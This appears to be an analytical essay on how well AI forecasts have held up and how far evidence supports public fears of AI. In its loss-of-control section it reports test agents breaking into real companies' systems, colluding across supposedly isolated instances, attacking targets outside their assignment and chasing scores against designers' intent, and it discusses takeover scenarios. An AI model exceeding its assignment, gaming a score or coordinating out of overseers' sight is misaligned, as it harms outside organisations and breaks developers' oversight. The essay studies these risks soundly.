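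Another problem with "AGI soon" is that people disagree about what counts as AGI. One solution is to name a judge. For example, one question in the institute's 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This makes the question answerable, but the answer depends on one person's opinion. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects more generally that the clear-cut questions in tournaments don't represent the messiness of real situations.

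### Sixty years of predicting human-level AI

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, predicted that a small group of scientists would make significant progress in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines this prediction and four others in detail.

Two years earlier, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, had looked for patterns in a much larger collection, 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

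The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. Of 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found little support for it.

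The finding about experts was based on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noted that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts.

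Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by profession. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% chose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups are small, but their predictions no longer look alike. The people working on AGI were among the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

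AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleaned the collection further by removing duplicates and survey averages, which left 65 predictions. All six predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI less than the median of 30 years away, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But people who make public predictions aren't typical of their field. A 1970s survey of computer scientists by Donald Michie suggests that most didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

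Armstrong and Sotala gave a good reason to distrust all such dates. Experts become skilled at prediction when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AGI in 20 years gets no such feedback. But the habit of saying "about 20 years" doesn't prove the more recent predictions wrong. Those made in 2010 were for about 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

### Benchmark forecasts

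Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked, often within a year. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and economic indicators.

A smaller experiment by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023 also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. According to Sarma and colleagues, performance on MATH, a set of competition problems, was far higher than most forecasters had thought likely. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt made the most accurate forecasts. Superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, were the least accurate, and they still underestimated progress in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

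Superforecasters are usually very accurate. A 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But they did badly on AI again in a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7% beforehand, while experts gave them 24.6%.

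The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Both scores are very poor, even though the experts had thought the event almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

These forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it is, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more than they do. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a program that extended the current trend, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the program.

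The same institute has since collected monthly forecasts from a standing panel. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the institute's report pointed out that 33% was only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The forecast was still far too low, but AI had improved less than it appears from the percentages.

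Forecasters may make such errors partly because they think in percentage points. In item response theory, scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, so the improvement that raises one model's score from 2% to 4% would raise another's from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. Benchmark scores that have barely changed for a year may therefore be about to rise quickly.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers and judged their predictions "just right" overall. Forecasts in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mixed in accuracy. The survey's 421 participants, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, expected unusually fast progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than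 people by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
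| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even the one overestimate of a benchmark score may have been due more to the test than to the models. OpenAI found flaws in SWE-bench Verified that may have made a score of 88% impossible for a model that hadn't memorized any answers.

Epoch AI found the error in the revenue forecast the most striking. Many participants seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure in the survey was also outdated, which explains part of the error.

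### Todd's comparison of October 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd suggests that developments they predicted in six months usually took six to 18 months.

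He calls that only a little too optimistic, which understates the error. A forecast is still close enough for planning the next year if the event takes up to three times as long as predicted. But if the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, superintelligence "in two years" could mean any time in the next six.

Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had often chosen a figure halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, because he wasn't sure which would continue. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low.

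AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm the result. Armstrong and Sotala had warned in 2012 that breakthroughs that depend on insight are much harder to predict than progress that depends on steady work, using famous mathematical problems as their example.

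The institute's panel looks better on this question than the survey does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If OpenAI's proof is correct, this happened 14 years before the deadline, and the forecast scores a respectable 0.16. A forecast with a distant deadline can score well even if people expected the event to happen much later than it did.

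The timing of Todd's comparison also favours his conclusion. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so in October some forecasts for the end of 2026 could already be shown to be too low, but none could yet be shown to be too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high. The timing can't explain the errors in the 2022 tournament, though, because its deadlines had passed.

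Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra raised her estimate to more than 100 hours in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*.

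Cotra's first forecast may turn out to be better than her revised one. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the upper end of her January range and less than half of her revised estimate. The comparison isn't final, because some weeks of the year remained and METR had changed its tasks. But the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, and Cotra herself warned against taking it literally. It was weak grounds for more than quadrupling her forecast, though she also cited examples of agents finishing projects that would take people weeks.

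She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 slightly overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. She still came third among the 421 participants in the survey that Epoch AI analysed.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts expected eight hours by 2030. If the 80% horizon is still about a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's November figure implies that AI has already passed eight hours, about four years earlier than they expected.

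### How *AI 2027* has done

The AI Futures Project checked its own *AI 2027* scenario in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. Averaging by category gave a pace of about 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of those predictions were about computing power, which the group considers less informative than direct measures of ability.

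The scenario's predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were correct, such as the prediction that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but often fail in practice. But the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real gap was no more than about two months.

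The grade depends on some debatable choices. METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario, but at 66% of the pace of the group's originally published curve, which contained an error. AI's effect on research speed scored especially badly. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, not because progress since then had been so slow.

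The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 give a similarly uneven picture.

| Measure | In the scenario or its model, end of 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $55 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic, September) |
| AI's effect on the speed of research | 1.9 times | About 1.7 times at Anthropic |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 working weeks | About 10 hours |

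The last entry again assumes that the 80% horizon is a quarter of METR's 50% figure. Three working weeks is 120 hours, so the horizon would have to double 3.6 more times, which would take about 13 months at METR's latest pace. The 1.7 figure is the group's reading of METR's report on Anthropic and doesn't measure exactly the same thing as the scenario's 1.9. Todd, citing the group's August update, puts the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

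Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is an impressive result for such a detailed story. If that pace held, the main event, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 rather than in 2027.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, published an earlier forecast in 2021, the essay "What 2026 Looks Like." Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, praises it as almost entirely right but lists some misses. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come.

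### Company leaders and Marcus

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrongly predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. Gary Marcus publicly offered to bet him a million dollars that it wouldn't be, but Musk didn't accept.

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code, and software companies differ greatly in how they use AI. Even at Anthropic, the figure was "over 80%" in May 2026, 14 months later. Amodei's forecast was much too early, but dismissing the idea altogether would have been less accurate.

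Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for naming a date but criticizes the prediction as imprecise and lacking earlier milestones to check. It proposes a more exact definition and gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true under it. The 6% forecast will get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.88 if the prediction comes true under that definition and 0.004 if it doesn't.

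Marcus has a mixed record too. He was right about Musk's deadline. But when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that progress in mathematics would be rapid, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems, and unless most of those proofs fail, Marcus was badly wrong.

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is a better test, because it has written milestones and a deadline at the end of 2027. Marcus said in September that AI had met none of them, but he was judging his own bet, and several of the milestones leave a lot of room for disagreement.

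### Why a good record on benchmarks may not carry over

These results contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But general progress in language models drove all four. If the outcomes had been certain to happen together or not at all, the chance could have been as high as one in 43. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake about language models rather than four.

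Several of the grades also come from the forecasters themselves. Cotra, Todd and the AI Futures Project deserve credit for publishing their misses, but each chose which predictions to count and how to count them. Publishing the data helps more than good intentions do. Grace was able to find Armstrong and Sotala's error because their spreadsheet was public.

Even an honest, independent record of forecasting benchmarks might not show who is right about transformative AI. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected it later. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mostly about what benchmark scores mean for real work, so both could forecast the scores perfectly and still disagree about AGI.

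In the 2022 tournament, the quarter of participants who were most accurate on short-term questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the rest. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

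## How far the evidence supports public fears

Most Americans expect AI to do some kind of harm, but the harms they most often expect don't require superintelligence. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July. The centre asked "what type of impact" AI would have on several areas of life over the next ten years, on a scale from "very positive" to "very negative". Of those surveyed, 69% expected a negative impact on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. But in the spring, 57% had told the centre that they expected AI to benefit medical research.

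People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In the spring survey, 29% of all respondents, or about 41% of those who were working, were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of 3,488 adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

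Three polls asked about human extinction, which Annenberg did not, and the answers depend heavily on the question. The polls are Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026); and a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

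| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| The Argument, May–June | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully answer "somewhat concerned" in the first poll and "unlikely" in the last. So the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned don't all expect a catastrophe. The September polls also followed widely reported warnings from Anthropic employees, which may have raised the numbers.

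Few people treat extinction as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs the publication's political data, thinks people see the danger as theoretical until it affects their own lives.

People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found the same order. Fear of losing control of AI extends beyond the United States. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a November survey of 1,800 Russian adults, in which 59% said fears of AI escaping human control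 were "definitely" or "rather" justified and 31% said they were exaggerated. Older Russians were the most worried, whereas in Annenberg's American survey the youngest adults most often expected harm to jobs.

### Harms that need only present systems

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range imitates a company's network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. Given the same amount of computing, a 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, given more computing, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

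The range has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results apply better to a poorly protected company than to a bank. AI also helps defenders. Williams notes that it has found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year. Owners benefit if they fix them before attackers find them, which is easier for a large software company than for a small hospital running old equipment.

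For biological weapons, the best direct test is more reassuring but much less current. In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, which was the main endpoint, compared with five of the 76 without.

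With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The result is good evidence that AI of that generation did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is a poor guide to the effect of late-2026 models, or to how much AI helps people who already have training and want help with one difficult step.

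The fear of fewer jobs has less evidence behind it so far. Payroll records suggest that young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground, while most firms report no change in their workforce. But Pew asked about the next 20 years, so present data can't prove the 71% wrong. Privacy, the most common worry in Annenberg's survey, depends mainly on what companies and governments choose to collect, which capability scores don't measure.

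### The argument for losing control

Fears of loss of control and extinction differ from other public fears because they depend on systems that don't yet exist. The case for taking them seriously has four premises.

1. Systems better than people at nearly all cognitive work may come soon.
2. They may pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. They would have the means to do great harm.
4. Institutions would not respond in time.

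All four have to hold for the argument to work, but they don't have to be certain. A person can reject one of them and still fear AI for another reason, such as a government using superintelligence against its own citizens.

### Whether such systems may come soon

The evidence for the first premise is the rapid growth in capabilities and the speed-up of research at Anthropic. More recently, in November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Williams, others have independently verified the proof.

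Some critics reject the premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* and call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it. But the argument requires systems that outperform people at the particular things that give power, such as research, hacking and strategy, not a single scale of intelligence on which machines pass people.

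Williams has a more modest objection, which he calls default scepticism. Extraordinary events are rare, so anyone who predicts the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is a sound starting point, but how much doubt should remain depends on later evidence. Suppose someone initially gave superintelligence by 2030 a chance of 1 in 200, or odds of 1 to 199. If the progress of recent years was ten times as likely in a world heading for superintelligence as in one that isn't, the odds become 10 to 199, or a chance of about 5%. Nobody can measure that factor of ten, but the example shows how a firm sceptic can remain one and still have good reason not to treat the chance as zero.

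### Whether they would pursue aims nobody intended

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

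These cases are weak evidence of hostile intent. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, which doesn't suggest a wish to harm people or a plan to take power. But the second premise doesn't require hostility. OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' skill, and the agents pursued a good score by means that OpenAI would have forbidden. Mother Jones describes this as a tendency to prioritize a good score over what the designers wanted.

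The attack is stronger evidence of competence than success on a cyber range, because a real company has defences that a range lacks. It also shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without anyone telling them to. However, these agents weren't good enough to stay hidden for long, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days.

Human error explains much of what happened. Both companies tested hacking ability in environments that were supposed to have no route to outside systems, but the isolation failed. An agent told to break into a simulated target, and accidentally connected to a real one, may simply be following instructions. If so, the remedy is better test environments, and the incidents are weak evidence of how AI would behave in ordinary use.

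A later test by the AI Security Institute is harder to explain that way, because it was run in simulation and nobody had connected the model to real systems by mistake. TNW reported in September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test. The percentages count completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it begins, so the rise doesn't establish that Astra is more willing to exceed its instructions.

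Good evidence therefore supports a weak form of the premise, that capable agents sometimes do harmful things their developers didn't want. The feared catastrophe would also require a system to keep an unwanted aim for a long time, across many situations, and hide it from people looking for it. The incidents don't demonstrate this, but they do give a reason to doubt developers who promise it can't happen, because the same developers failed to keep agents inside a test.

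### Whether they would have the means

Mother Jones reports that Cotra expects AI systems emerging from a self-improvement loop could quickly develop novel weapons and easily overpower humanity in a conflict. The cyber tests are the best evidence that software alone can do serious damage. Hospitals, banks and power grids depend on computers, and one successful agent can run as thousands of copies.

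But damaging a society is much easier than taking it over or killing everyone in it. To keep running, AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, all of which depend on human workers. Language models that control a simulated humanoid robot still have trouble loading a dishwasher. The biology trial also suggests that knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it, at least for beginners.

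Those who fear takeover reply that a superintelligent system could get people to do its physical work by persuading, paying or threatening them, as human leaders do. That seems possible and would remove the need for good robots, but it would also give people many more chances to notice and refuse. The reply is strongest for systems far more capable than any that exist, so the evidence for this premise can only be as good as the evidence for the first. Current tests support a fear of damaging attacks, but they can't show whether a much better system could win a conflict against everyone else, including people with other AI systems on their side.

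### Whether institutions would respond in time

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, says that when OpenAI's agents hacked another company, neither company knew at first. It adds that prominent politicians on the left and right have called for federal action, but that little has followed. Outside inspection is still largely voluntary. Mother Jones points out that organisations like METR get access only when a company's own policy allows it, and that the bank examiners Anthropic has compared them to are much more independent.

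However, institutions have responded to the warnings they have received, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. Voters would probably support further action. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac found that 86% support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

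Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary institutions can keep AI under control without drastic measures because slow adoption gives them time. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still counts existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and is glad that people study them.

The argument from slow adoption is persuasive for harms that come through wide use, since hospitals and courts can refuse a bad product. It is less persuasive for a system that causes trouble inside the company that built it, before anyone else adopts it. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from a test rather than a product. Competition also makes delay harder. In the CBS poll, most Americans wanted slower development, but most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China. A company or country that slows down alone may just let a less careful rival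 take the lead.

Speed matters more to this premise than to any other. If AI takes 15 years to go from today's level to far beyond human ability, governments will see many smaller accidents first and can learn from them, but they may see only a few if it takes one year. The sceptics' doubts about the first premise are therefore reasons to be more hopeful about this one.

### The warnings of November 2026

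Several prominent forecasters concluded in November that the fast scenario had become likely. After METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Christiano said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would fall. Lifland, quoted on thezvi, was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months.

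It isn't always clear which outcome such statements refer to. In an exchange that Mowshowitz also quotes, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use "loss of control" to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. People could lose control in the second sense without noticing for years. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. He thinks humanity could pass the first point in 2027 but probably won't.

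Mother Jones calls the idea of a government overthrown by May an outlier, even among people who fear AI takeover. It also describes those people as a small world, in which Cotra and Christiano are married. Such ties don't make their arguments wrong, but they do mean that alarm from several of these experts shouldn't be counted as independent evidence, especially when all of them had just read the same METR report.

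Most of the doubt concerns the report itself. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who found that it "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions, and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs better evidence. Later that month, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and, on a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress. The two companies may really differ, or the measures may not be similar enough to compare. Either way, OpenAI's result should have lowered confidence in any forecast that depended on AI speeding up research everywhere.

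The alarm is still some evidence, because Cotra and Christiano know the field well and Cotra has often published forecasts that others could check. A reader who knew nothing else should worry more on learning that the two of them had become more worried, though how much more depends on the evidence they cite.

### What experts' probabilities are worth

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone are nicknamed p(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

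AI Impacts varied the wording of a question about extinction risk in its 2023 survey of AI researchers. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median was 5%. Another group gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so its probability should be no higher. The higher median suggests that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

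Professional forecasters are much less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Harford also describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of the world's people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The project also covers losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which is useful because these happen often enough, or may soon, for someone to check the forecasts.

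The four premises help to explain the spread. If a person gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 41%. At 50% each, it is 6%, and at 20% each, 0.16%. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore reach estimates for the conclusion that differ by a factor of hundreds, and they have no past event to help them judge who is closer.

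Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no similar cases. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a stranger's guess doesn't provide it.

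Critics of numerical risk estimates are right that a figure like 10% looks more scientific than it is. But a government that does nothing is also guessing, even if it never states a number, that the risk is small enough to ignore. A policy should therefore make sense across a wide range of probabilities, say from 0.1% to 10%, so that it doesn't depend on anyone's exact figure.

### Whether a small chance is enough

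Williams reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. For him, a responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving fast and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something machines can't copy. Because such a sceptic can't rule out that superintelligence is near, Williams thinks the possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

The lack of a decisive argument against these fears isn't enough to support them, because very few predictions about the future face such an argument. Williams must also show that the chance is large enough to matter, and he cites trends and forecasting records as evidence. His other point, that the believers are right about the direction of change, supports preparing for much more capable AI, but it gives less support to the fear of takeover, which depends so much on the speed of change.

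The AI forecasters' upper limit for the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.5%. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, the expected loss would be at most 4 million lives, or about a million a year. Road accidents kill roughly as many people each year. By this rough measure, even forecasters who think a catastrophe very unlikely describe a risk that deserves serious public effort.

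The comparison is limited because governments know that seat belts save lives, but nobody knows how much a given AI policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A policy's value depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. A policy that lowered the chance from 0.5% to 0.4% would save up to 800,000 lives in expectation, but one that drove research to less careful companies could cause as many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor expect drastic measures against superintelligence to make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Harford adds that attention is limited, so worry about AI can distract people from nuclear war or the next pandemic.

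Some philosophers object to any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because anyone can invent a disaster and demand money to prevent it. The problem is manageable if we count only people now alive, since a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, which wouldn't justify much. It becomes serious if we also count everyone who might live in the future, because their number could be large enough to outweigh almost any improbability. The case for concern about AI doesn't depend on counting future people, as long as the chance of extinction is nearer to one in 200 than to one in a billion.

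Preparing for superintelligence can be reasonable even if it is not near. If good safeguards take ten years to develop, someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 should want the work to start by 2030, and earlier if the date could be wrong by several years. A later date does change which measures make sense. Outside audits, prompt accident reporting and better computer security would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrives, because AI agents being tested have already broken into real companies. A long halt to development would delay medical advances and other benefits, so justifying one would take stronger evidence that the danger is close.
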